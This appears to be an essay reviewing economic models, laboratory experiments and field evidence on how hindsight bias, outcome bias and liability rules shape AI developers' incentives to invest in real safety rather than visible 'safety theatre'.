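If a politician chooses Y and it works, voters conclude that only an informed person would have chosen it. If X works, they put the chance that the politician is informed at 50 per cent, and if either policy fails, at zero. An uninformed politician thinks X has a 60 per cent chance of working and Y a 40 per cent chance. The politician's expected reputation is therefore 30 per cent from X (0.6 × 50) and 40 per cent from Y (0.4 × 100), so the politician chooses Y even though it is less likely to work.

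Voters with hindsight bias forget the forecast and think that whichever policy succeeded was the obvious choice. They give the same credit, 62.5 per cent, for any success. The uninformed politician can now expect 37.5 per cent credit from choosing X and only 25 per cent from choosing Y, so the politician follows the forecast. Schuett and Wagner conclude that the bias can discipline politicians and so make society better off. It does so only if the public information is fairly weak, because even without the bias the uninformed politician would follow a stronger forecast, such as one that gave X a 70 per cent chance.

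An AI company's chief executive could face the same temptation to release a system against expert warnings, because they would look like a visionary if nothing went wrong. Hindsight bias would weaken that temptation, since people who thought afterwards that the release was obviously safe would admire the executive less for taking the risk. But the model concerns reputation for skill, not payment for harm, so it gives no reason to welcome hindsight bias in a negligence trial.

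Hindsight bias may also do other harm. In *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (2024), American respondents at the peak of the first wave of Covid-19 believed that they had supported much stricter restrictions at its start than they had. The researchers randomly varied the strength of this bias and found that it lowered trust in the government. If people punish leaders for following a policy they themselves favoured at the time, leaders learn little about which policies to choose.

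### When others bear part of the blame

If the developer bears only half the blame, project A would save it $3m and cost $4m, so the developer does nothing. It would need to bear more than two-thirds of the blame to profit from A. Jurors who shift some of the blame from an AI system to its user or victim can remove the incentive for a good safety project, even if they still hold the developer mostly responsible.

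The developer's incentive also depends on who bears the other half. Victims have no contract with the developer, so they cannot pay it to be more careful. Deployers do have one, and if project A would also cut their share of the blame by $3m, they should be willing to pay up to $3m more for a model that includes it. The developer would then have a reason to do the project.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this kind of bargaining. A provider trains a large language model, and several competing deployers build products on it. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training and bargains with each deployer over fees, and the deployers then add safety training of their own. Accidents become rarer as total safety data grows, with diminishing returns. In the basic version, only the deployers pay for accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest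 because it can charge more for a safer model.

Tsoy then moves part of the existing liability to the provider. The provider passes its new costs on to the deployers through higher fees, so every company's safety spending and profits stay the same. In a market like this, whether courts blame the developer or the deployer doesn't affect safety, as long as they blame one of them for the full amount.

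Additional liability has two opposing effects on safety investment. It makes each accident more expensive, which encourages companies to spend more on safety. It also makes the business less profitable, so companies sell less and have less to gain from making each unit safer. Investment rises if safety training can prevent most of the extra cost, and falls if much of that cost would arise even with a perfectly trained model.

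The provider may also spend too little, because it pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees, and the deployers then keep part of the benefit. Suppose project A would save everyone together $6m and the provider can bargain for half of that. It would get $3m for a project that costs $4m. The deployers would all gain if they paid the provider to do it, but they don't do so when each bargains separately. Competing deployers, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, since each wants an advantage over its rivals.

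Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that deployers know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate, so its results do not cover the situations that matter most for safety theatre. Deployers who cannot see project A have no reason to pay more for it.

### When nobody can see the developer's work

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) assumes that accuracy is hidden. In its model, a user such as a doctor or engineer decides whether to take a risky action that may harm others. An AI system gives a recommendation, which is correct when the system is reliable. Otherwise the recommendation is a hallucination, a confident answer based on false information, and is right only half the time. The user can pay to check the answer, but the check misses some hallucinations.

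If the user is liable, the user checks as often as is best for society, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because users cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to avoid paying damages, but the user may check too little and take too many risks. Users who worry about their reputation are more careful, sometimes too careful.

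De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be better than developer liability only if it makes users check AI systems and checking is worthwhile. Once the systems are accurate enough that nobody needs to check them, developer liability is better, because only the developer's investment still needs encouraging. If outsiders could observe accuracy, however, user liability would give everyone the right incentives, because users would pay more for a better system and the developer would profit from improving it.

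Good checking by users lowers the risk of harm, but it can also reduce the developer's incentive to improve the system. Suppose the risky action would cause $20m of harm in 30 per cent of cases. An unreliable system wrongly recommends it in half of those cases, so making the system fully reliable prevents $3m of expected harm. If users catch 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, the developer would have paid for only $0.6m of that harm, so it gains less from making the system reliable.

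De Chiara and colleagues show that if the law makes users liable for harm unless they checked the AI's answer, some will check only to shift liability to the developer, which is a form of safety theatre. For example, a user might be willing to take an action with a 2 per cent chance of causing $1m in harm whatever the check found, because the action is usually safe. Without a check, the user's expected liability is $20,000. If the user checks and finds nothing wrong, the developer has to pay for any harm instead.

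A check that catches 90 per cent of hallucinations lowers the user's expected liability by only $2,000, because it usually finds the problem and leaves the user responsible. A check that catches 20 per cent lowers it by $16,000, so a worse check benefits the user more, even though it doesn't change the risk. A rule that rewards people for carrying out a procedure, regardless of what it achieves, can therefore create demand for bad procedures.

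De Chiara and colleagues also suggest a use for voluntary promises, such as Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. In the model, such a promise makes the company's investment credible even though nobody can see that investment, because the company loses money if it does not invest. The promise costs a careless developer more than a careful one, whereas both can publish the same safety framework.

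De Chiara and colleagues assume that everyone can pay for the harm they cause, and that the developer cannot buy anything that only makes it look careful. If it could, developer liability would work less well than they predict.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10bn in harm, and its developer has assets of $1bn. The expected harm is $10m, but the developer's expected loss is only 0.1 per cent of $1bn, or $1m. It will refuse to pay $4m for a precaution that removes 60 per cent of the risk, although this would prevent $6m of expected harm.

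Shavell calls such a company "judgment proof", and gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may invest too little in the plant's safety, or build a plant that should not be built at all. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, outcome-driven blame has no further effect, because ten times more harm or public anger adds nothing to the cost the company expects. Only a very large disaster would bankrupt the largest AI companies, but far less harm could bankrupt many smaller ones.

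Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because reasonable care then frees a developer from liability instead of only making liability less likely. Suppose that reasonable care costs $0.8m and removes 60 per cent of the risk. Under strict liability, the developer with $1bn expects to pay $1m without care. With care, it would pay $0.8m and still face $0.4m in expected liability, a total of $1.2m, so it takes no care. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $0.8m and it takes care.

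Shavell's result assumes that safety takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. One reason money matters is that a company bankrupted by a disaster would have lost the money anyway, so its safety spending in effect comes out of the victims' compensation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that negligence can be worse than, as good as or better than strict liability, depending on the kind of precaution and whether it costs money. Most safety measures cost AI developers money, so the argument for negligence is weaker for them than Shavell's model suggests.

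Governments sometimes limit liability on purpose. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards in return. In Shavell's model, however, a cap has the same effect as having few assets, so it would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters unless the accompanying standards compensated for this.

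### Strict liability

Strict liability would remove the developer's main incentive to choose project B, because a court would no longer ask how careful the developer had been. The developer would owe $100m after an accident, so B would cost it $13.5m in total and it would choose A. Jurors' hindsight bias would also matter less. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to AI products.

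Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a product. In the example with four levels of spending, a developer that spends $2m has taken reasonable care but still leaves $4m of expected harm. Suppose the product earns $5m before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing for accidents and makes a $3m profit, but society loses $1m once the harm is counted. Under strict liability, the developer would lose that $1m itself and would not release the product.

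But strict liability does not make up for a lack of assets, and it may make that problem worse. If only the developer is liable, users have less reason to check what the system does, as in the model of hallucinations. Courts may still divide the damages between several parties, so a developer can gain by making the user look responsible. Strict liability also applies only in court, so customers, journalists and regulators may still forgive a company that has published an impressive framework. If their reactions cost more than lawsuits do, project B keeps much of its value.

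### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents if the developer's conduct also created a risk of an uninsurable disaster, even if that conduct was not malicious or reckless. Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so the proposal would make developers pay for that risk in advance.

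Suppose a flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10m accident and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the $10bn disaster. The disaster's expected harm is $10m a year, of which the developer would expect to pay only $1m. If a court adds $900m to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment rises by the missing $9m a year.

The proposal corrects for luck in outcome-driven blame, because the developer pays for what its conduct could have caused. It would also give developers a strong reason to investigate small failures that might be signs of larger ones.

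The objections are serious too. In this example, the punitive damages are 90 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If they put it at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the same calculation would give $1.8bn, more than the developer owns. The developer would still pay nothing for a near miss, since there would be no victim to sue.

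Punitive damages could also give developers a new reason to look safer without reducing the risk of disaster. A developer that prevents the small accident but leaves the chance of the disaster unchanged saves $9.1m a year in expected damages. Weil's proposal works only if the fixes that prevent small accidents also tend to prevent large ones, or if courts can distinguish the fixes that do from those that don't.

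### Compulsory insurance

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. The developer with $1bn would pay a premium of about $10m to cover the whole $10bn, and nine-tenths of that would cover losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, which would make the developer pay for the full risk every year, whether or not the disaster happened.

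The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can verify the developer's precautions. If it can verify the $4m precaution that removes 60 per cent of the risk, it can lower the premium from $10m to $4m, and the developer will take the precaution. If it cannot, the premium stays the same and the developer gains nothing from being careful. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance would then lead to no care at all, which is worse than letting the company risk its own assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of a business even when their activity is worthwhile.

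An insurer sets its premium before an accident, when hindsight cannot affect it, and loses money if it misjudges the risk. But a liability insurer covers what the developer is held liable for, which can differ from the harm done. In the original case of projects A and B, its expected payout is $4m if the developer does A and $3.8m if it does B, so it would charge a lower premium for B, the safety theatre. Insurance would reward risk reduction only if the developer's liability matched the harm, as it does under strict liability.

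Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews mixed evidence from other industries on whether insurance makes companies safer. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for safety research. They have also charged too little in order to win customers, and have encouraged companies to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's safety efforts outweigh the carelessness that coverage causes. This is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers can punish a company for a faulty product but markets do little to protect anyone else.

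Trout proposes requiring only a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, they would jointly own one specialised insurer, and they could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. An insurer without competitors has no need to underprice the risk, and developers that share losses have a reason to monitor one another. Trout thinks the plan would work best if developers were liable regardless of fault.

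Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research. Setting the premium is the hardest practical problem. Insurers can usually draw on many past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe, so the insurer would have to rely on evaluations of the developer's systems. If those evaluations measured the framework and the annual report but missed the rewritten code, the premium would reward the wrong project.

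Shavell discusses direct safety regulation as another remedy. A regulator can require project A regardless of the developer's assets or share of the blame, as long as it knows that A is the right project and can verify that the developer has done it. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces the provider's safety spending, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect audits. If audits were imperfect, regulators would face the same difficulty as jurors, customers and insurers, and a developer could again gain more from safety work that regulators can see than from work that prevents accidents.

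## Experiments on how people act when they are judged by results

The economic models apply only if companies foresee how others will judge them. Economists have studied whether people foresee such judgments by pairing participants in laboratories. One participant makes a decision that affects the other, who can then reward or punish it with real money. Economists call the decision-maker the agent and the judge the principal.

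### Fines for bad luck

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, ran such an experiment with 266 students at two American universities. The judge started with $7 and one winning number on a die, and won another $6 if a winning number came up. The decision-maker started with $13 and could buy the judge up to four more winning numbers for 50 cents each. Each extra number was worth $1 to the judge on average (a sixth of $6), so buying all four gave the pair the highest combined earnings on average. The judge could then fine the decision-maker up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine. The students played 13 rounds and changed partners at random each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

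Judges always knew how many numbers the decision-maker had bought, and the rest was luck. When they also saw the die roll before setting the fine, they fined decision-makers 67 cents less after a win than after a loss for the same number of purchases. Each extra number bought lowered the fine by 36 cents, so losing the roll raised the fine about as much as buying two fewer numbers, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in purchases.

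In other sessions, judges set the fine before they learned the result, and each extra number lowered the fine by 57 cents. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that hiding luck made fines twice as responsive to effort, but they estimated the increase at 58 per cent. This increase was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and not significant under a stricter method (p = 0.13).

Letting judges see the die weakened the incentive to buy numbers by less than the gap between 36 and 57 cents suggests. Each extra number also raised the chance of winning by one in six, and a win saved 67 cents, which adds about 11 cents to the 36. An extra number therefore saved decision-makers about 47 cents in expected fines when judges saw the die, compared with 57 cents when they did not. At 50 cents a number, a selfish decision-maker who knew these averages would buy only if the judge could not see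 the die. But both savings are close to the price, and decision-makers did not know which kind of session they were in, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have bought less if they had known that judges could see the die.

The fines backfired with people who had already done everything they could. A one-dollar fine led those who had bought all four numbers to buy 0.19 fewer in the next round, while it led those who had bought fewer than four to buy 0.12 more.

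### Two remedies that failed

Brownback and Kuhn let judges choose whether to look at the die, so those who wanted to be fair could avoid looking. When looking was free, 90 per cent looked, and when it cost 25 cents, 30 per cent did. Having the choice didn't make judges fairer. With it, an extra number lowered their fines by only 7 cents.

The researchers also recruited 99 people online as outside judges, who had no stake in the die and had to pay out of their own money to impose fines. These judges, too, fined bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Disappointment at losing $6 therefore can't be the whole explanation, and jurors, who are also outsiders, may do the same.

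Another 100 people saw a single round and guessed how many numbers the decision-maker had bought on average over all 13 rounds, with a $1 prize for a close guess. Seeing a win raised their guesses about as much as seeing an extra 0.25 standard deviations of effort. People apparently treat luck as a sign of character. But this effect is much smaller than luck's effect on fines, so mistaken beliefs about character probably explain only part of the bias.

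The decision-makers understood the bias better than the judges did. In one version, before the judge set the fine, they saw the die and chose whether to show it to the judge. They showed 85 per cent of wins but only 46 per cent of losses. When showing the die cost 25 cents, 64 per cent of winners paid to show it. Among losers, 40 per cent gave up a 25-cent payment to keep the loss hidden.

Paying 25 cents to show a win lowered the fine by about 44 cents, while paying 50 cents for an extra winning number lowered it by 35 cents. Spending money on what the judge sees, without changing the judge's odds, comes close to safety theatre. However, decision-makers could only show a true result, and they had already bought their numbers by then, so the experiment does not show that publicity displaced effort. The judges also did not know that the decision-maker controlled what they saw, whereas a journalist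 reading a press release knows that the company controls its content.

### Rewards and blame for risky choices

In *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), a decision-maker chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of a judge, for example a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a guaranteed $9. Everyone watched the die roll that settled the lottery. The judge then divided up to $15 of the researchers' money between the decision-maker and another randomly chosen participant. Judges could not keep any of it, so they gained nothing by giving the decision-maker less.

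When the decision-maker chose the lottery, judges paid more after a win, which could be simple gratitude. The cases in which the decision-maker chose the certain payment are more revealing. The judge received the same amount whatever the die showed, but still paid the decision-maker less if the rejected lottery would have won. The difference was significant in six of the seven rounds with enough data. The bias persisted when judges had to pay for the rewards themselves and when the experiment lasted 25 rounds instead of ten.

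Gurdal and colleagues think people in these experiments follow a habit from ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, judges rarely see how much care someone took over a decision, so a bad result is some evidence of carelessness, and rewarding good results encourages care. *Why Blame?*, a University of Melbourne summary of the research, draws the "dismal lesson" that good behaviour may sometimes require blaming people for events they cannot control. If this explanation is right, the habit is least useful in experiments, where judges can see effort, and more useful with AI developers, whose precautions outsiders mostly can't see.

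People still seem to judge decision-makers by results when they deal with the same one repeatedly. In an investment experiment at Tilburg University, 67 pairs of students stayed together for five rounds. The decision-maker invested the judge's 100 points in an asset that lost the whole stake two times in three and otherwise returned a profit of 250 per cent. Because the pairs stayed together, judges had good reason to reward the level of investment they wanted to see again. They paid an average of 29 points after a success and 11 after a failure, and 19 when they had to pay before learning the result. In a later experiment by the same researchers, judges told the decision-maker how much to invest. They were more satisfied with people who ignored the request and got lucky than with people who followed it and lost.

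### When the worse choice usually looks better

*Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) shows why rewarding good luck may do harm rather than even out over time. Suppose a decision-maker picks one of these lotteries for a judge, and each of the three results is equally likely.

| Lottery | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
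| Worse | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The better lottery has higher top, middle and lowest prizes, so everyone should prefer it whatever their attitude to risk. But the worse lottery pays more under results 2 and 3. A judge who gives a bonus whenever the chosen lottery pays more than the other will reward choosing the better lottery one time in three and the worse lottery two times in three, so a decision-maker who wants the bonus should pick the worse one.

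Loewenfeld compares this to a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Suppose the dike costs $10m a year and, without it, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a flood that causes $400m in damage.

| Choice | No flood (95%) | Flood (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike | −$10m | −$10m | −$10m |
| No dike | $0 | −$400m | −$20m |

Not building the dike costs twice as much on average, but it looks like the right choice in 19 years out of 20. Voters who re-elect politicians whose choices turned out well will usually re-elect the one who didn't build it.

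Judges go wrong here because they count how often a choice looked right but ignore how much better it was than the alternative. The politician will build the dike only if the punishment after a flood is more than 19 times the punishment for building a dike that nobody needed. A company that had to pay the full $400m would have the right incentive, as in the models of strict liability. But people's punishments may not rise that steeply with the damage, judging by the responses to the stories about the factory robot.

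Loewenfeld ran an experiment with 282 participants in Toulouse, in which judges decided whether a €10 bonus went to their own decision-maker or to another one chosen at random. When judges chose a lottery for themselves, they took the better one 94 per cent of the time. Judges who decided on the bonus before the result was known gave it to their own decision-maker 86 per cent of the time if that person had chosen the better lottery, and 34 per cent of the time if they had chosen the worse one.

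Judges who knew the result behaved very differently. In one pair of lotteries, they rewarded the better choice 90 per cent of the time when it had paid far more than the alternative, but only 24 per cent of the time when it had paid far less. Where the worse lottery usually paid more, 71 per cent of the judges whose bonuses favoured one lottery over the other favoured the worse one, although they had picked the better one for themselves. This preference for the worse lottery disappeared when Loewenfeld rearranged the same prizes so that the better lottery usually paid more.

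About two-thirds of the judges seemed to look only at the result, and most of the rest only at the choice. Those who looked at results tended to answer faster and to do worse on a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Loewenfeld takes this as a sign that they were making a mistake rather than expressing a considered view.

### Whether decision-makers foresee the bias

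Loewenfeld also paid decision-makers for accurate predictions of when they would get the bonus. Most correctly predicted that the worse lottery would earn the bonus more often, but only in the cases where that lottery usually paid more. If anything, they overestimated the bias. Judges' bonuses fitted a model that gave 59 per cent of the weight to results, whereas decision-makers expected 79 per cent.

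Even so, most decision-makers chose the better lottery, including most of those who expected it to cost them the bonus. Loewenfeld attributes this to a failure of strategic reasoning, because economics students and people with high scores on the reflection test were more likely to act on their predictions. Kindness is a less convincing explanation, since it would require many decision-makers to care more about the judge's money than about their own.

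An experiment with 144 students found a larger effect on behaviour. Decision-makers knew whether their client preferred high or low risk, and the client's rating affected their pay. When clients also saw how other clients had done, their ratings depended more on results, and the share of decisions that matched the client's preference fell from 76 to 57 per cent. The increased bias towards results in the ratings was only part of the cause. Showing other clients' results also made decision-makers ignore preferences more often in a version where ratings did not affect pay and did not become more biased.

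*The Foresighted Outcome Effect* (Lerer, 2020), a dissertation at the Hebrew University, tests whether people change their decisions when they expect others to judge them with hindsight. In an investment game, people took fewer risks if they expected a judge to know the result than if they expected the judge not to know it. Coaches at a Jerusalem youth basketball club also became more cautious when they faced decisions from their own work, which is useful evidence because they were experienced and the problems were familiar. The extra caution remained when judges could also see how the rejected option would have turned out.

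Decision-makers were more cautious when judges could punish them, but not when Lerer let judges give rewards instead. This may help explain why most of Loewenfeld's decision-makers, who were also playing for a bonus, did not act on what they foresaw. Blame for an AI failure is closer to a punishment than a reward, so developers may react to it more than to praise for a good safety record.

Acting cautiously does not always reduce risk. In Lerer's game, the safe option gave a certain result, so choosing it avoided any loss the judge could punish. In the dike example, doing nothing avoids blame in most years but leaves the largest risk in place. Delaying the release of an AI system is like choosing the safe option in Lerer's game, while skipping a precaution against a rare disaster is like doing nothing about the dike. The same fear of blame could therefore make a developer hesitate over a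 product that might embarrass it next month and neglect a danger that will probably not appear for years.

### Students and companies

Companies have lawyers and analysts to work out how others will judge them, so Loewenfeld's results suggest they would be more likely than the average student to exploit the bias. In a seminar abstract, Loewenfeld suggests that the bias matters most with sophisticated decision-makers such as politicians, chief executives and fund managers. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is a correlation within a group made up mostly of undergraduates, with a €10 bonus at stake.

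Companies also deal with the same customers, investors and regulators for years, which gives judges time to notice what they are encouraging. The Tilburg pairs had only five rounds. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) planned an online experiment in which some decision-makers would choose repeatedly for the same judge and learn each time whether they had earned the bonus. Judges would see a summary of the incentives they had created and could then revise some of their bonuses. If outcome bias is a mistake, many judges should correct it. Loewenfeld aimed for 880 participants and had listed the experiment as completed by February 2026, but the public registry entry contained no results.

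In most of these experiments, the judge also receives the money at risk. An AI developer's shareholders profit from a release, while much of the harm may fall on strangers. Shareholders who judge by results would therefore have even less reason than the dike-building politician's voters to reward a precaution against a rare accident. A court, however, can order damages in proportion to the harm, which a judge with a fixed €10 bonus or a $4 limit on fines could not do. So the neglect of rare disasters is more plausible where the penalty for failure is capped, as with a manager's bonus or an election, than where a solvent company expects to pay for all the harm.

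The students also knew the exact odds, and judges could see what decision-makers had done. Outsiders who judge a real AI failure rarely know the odds or what the developers did, so some of their blame may not be bias.

None of these experiments offered decision-makers a measure that looked protective but did nothing. The closest equivalent was paying to show a lucky die, but that revealed a true fact. A direct test of the theatre hypothesis would have to offer a choice between a hidden precaution and a cheap visible substitute, like projects A and B, and let judges set the penalty after seeing the damage.

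## Records from disaster policy, medicine and data security

Researchers have matched records of choices made by governments, doctors and hospitals with the votes, injuries and data breaches that followed. These decision-makers live with the results for years, whereas students in laboratory experiments face a judge for only a few rounds. The records cover real money and real harm, and some show whether a precaution worked. But researchers could not assign disasters at random, so other explanations often remain possible.

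### Voters and disaster spending

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in almost every American county for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so their results come from counties where spending changed more than elsewhere.

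When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

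The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap widened over time. The table shows spending per person in the three years before each election.

| Type of spending | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, without firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |
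| Preparedness, with firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.02 | $1.22 | $1.75 | $3.55 |

Most of the firefighting grants in the last column were a response to terrorism. Two officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that relief had grown partly because of criticism, mostly about failures to help victims, after events such as the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. If they are right, blame for severe disasters changed what the government bought, but the change improved the response to later disasters and did little to prevent damage.

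To estimate what this cost, Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness spending with later damage. Raising preparedness by 1 per cent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar thus prevented about $7.37 of damage in that cycle. The total rises to about $15 when later cycles are included, assuming 4 per cent annual interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation.

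That figure is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it rejected would probably have saved less. Other estimates are lower, but even the lowest implies that preparedness saves more than it costs. Petkov (2021) puts the savings in American panel studies, including Healy and Malhotra's, at between $1.15 and $7 per dollar. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) estimates that federal grants for reducing disaster damage save $6 per dollar.

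Relief does help victims, however, and it may also prevent some damage. Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect of relief on future losses, but *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses* (Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber, 2017) found that 1 per cent more spending on recovery and clean-up reduced hurricane damage by 0.12 per cent. The same increase in spending on risk reduction and warnings reduced it by 0.21 per cent.

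Voters also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. Some of their support may therefore reflect gratitude for money rather than admiration for a government that looks active. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be refunding the customers its product had harmed.

### Whether voters object to prevention or never hear of it

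Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value disaster prevention. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

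People may answer survey questions generously when no real tax is at stake, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine out of 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all comparable referendums. The sample is small, and politicians held some of these votes just after a disaster, when support was probably high.

Both sets of results can be true, because Gilens and colleagues told participants what each governor had done, whereas the voters in Healy and Malhotra's records had to find out for themselves. News programmes show relief arriving after a hurricane and rarely mention a flood that a new drain prevented. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that people care more about help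 after a disaster than about preparing for one. Politicians who believe this have little reason to advertise prevention.

Evidence from France suggests that mayors there face the same problem as American presidents. Morvan and Paty's *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) examines French towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster significantly lowered a mayor's chance of winning. Having a prevention plan limited the damage to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for it. The penalty for bad luck is clearer in France than in the American records, where the amount of damage had no significant effect on votes for the president's party.

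Living through a disaster does not seem to teach people the value of prevention either. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found no systematic link between having experienced a disaster and wanting more preparedness. But support for a measure rose when they told randomly chosen participants that it was more effective or cheaper. A developer that wants credit for prevention may therefore gain more from explaining what a safeguard achieves than from waiting for the public to learn from accidents.

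Publicity can also change what governments do. Magontier (2020) found that American communities hit by severe storms responded with significantly more projects to limit future damage where newspapers covered storms heavily, but not where coverage was low. Magontier suggests that local governments may avoid these projects because they would reveal the risk to property investors. An AI developer could have a similar motive to avoid adding safeguards, since a new one would reveal a risk to customers.

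Disaster policy resembles AI development in that the public sees harm much more easily than prevention, but it is a poor match in other ways. Damaging weather is common. In 95 per cent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, a county had suffered at least one event that caused $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. Severe AI accidents are rarer, so voters and customers would have even fewer chances to compare careful developers with careless ones. Researchers can see what a government spent on precautions from public budgets, whereas much of a developer's safety work is internal. Politicians lose only votes, but a solvent developer may have to pay for the harm.

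### Near misses at NASA

A near miss gives an organisation a warning without the damage of a failure. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people recognise that warning. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, because the danger felt smaller to them.

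Some of this could be sensible learning. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a certain fault destroys a spacecraft in half of cases or in a tenth, so they estimate a 30 per cent chance of loss when it occurs. If the fault occurs once without harm, the lower figure becomes more plausible, and the estimate should fall to about 24 per cent. But the engineers have also learned that the fault occurs at all. If they had expected it in one mission in 1,000 and now expect it in one in 50, their estimate of the risk of loss per mission should rise from 0.03 to about 0.5 per cent. A manager who remembers only that the spacecraft survived would lower that estimate instead of raising it.

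How people think about a near miss seems to matter. According to a research abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. In other experiments, subtle messages about accountability, the importance of the project and the need for caution led business students and NASA staff to examine near misses more critically. But psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of subtle prompts, so a company should not rely on such messages alone.

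It is less certain that people make the same mistake outside experiments. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's research on two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the second warning because the first was a false alarm. Dillon concludes that reactions depend on the kind of near miss and on personal factors.

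NASA is better placed to learn from failures than most AI developers, because it loses its own spacecraft when a mission fails and employs people to look for faults. If its staff still treated lucky managers as successful, a developer could easily do the same when an agent deletes a folder that happens to hold only dummy files. Such small failures are probably much more common in AI than in spaceflight, so developers have more warnings to learn from, but often only the developer or the user knows about them.

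### Doctors after a bad outcome

Doctors make the same decisions many times, so researchers can compare what they did before and after a patient came to harm. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) did this in Ontario for warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. After one of their patients bled while taking the drug, doctors had 21 per cent lower odds of prescribing it to later patients. A doctor who had prescribed it to 50 patients in 100 would then prescribe it to about 44. The statistical evidence is borderline, because the data are also compatible with no change.

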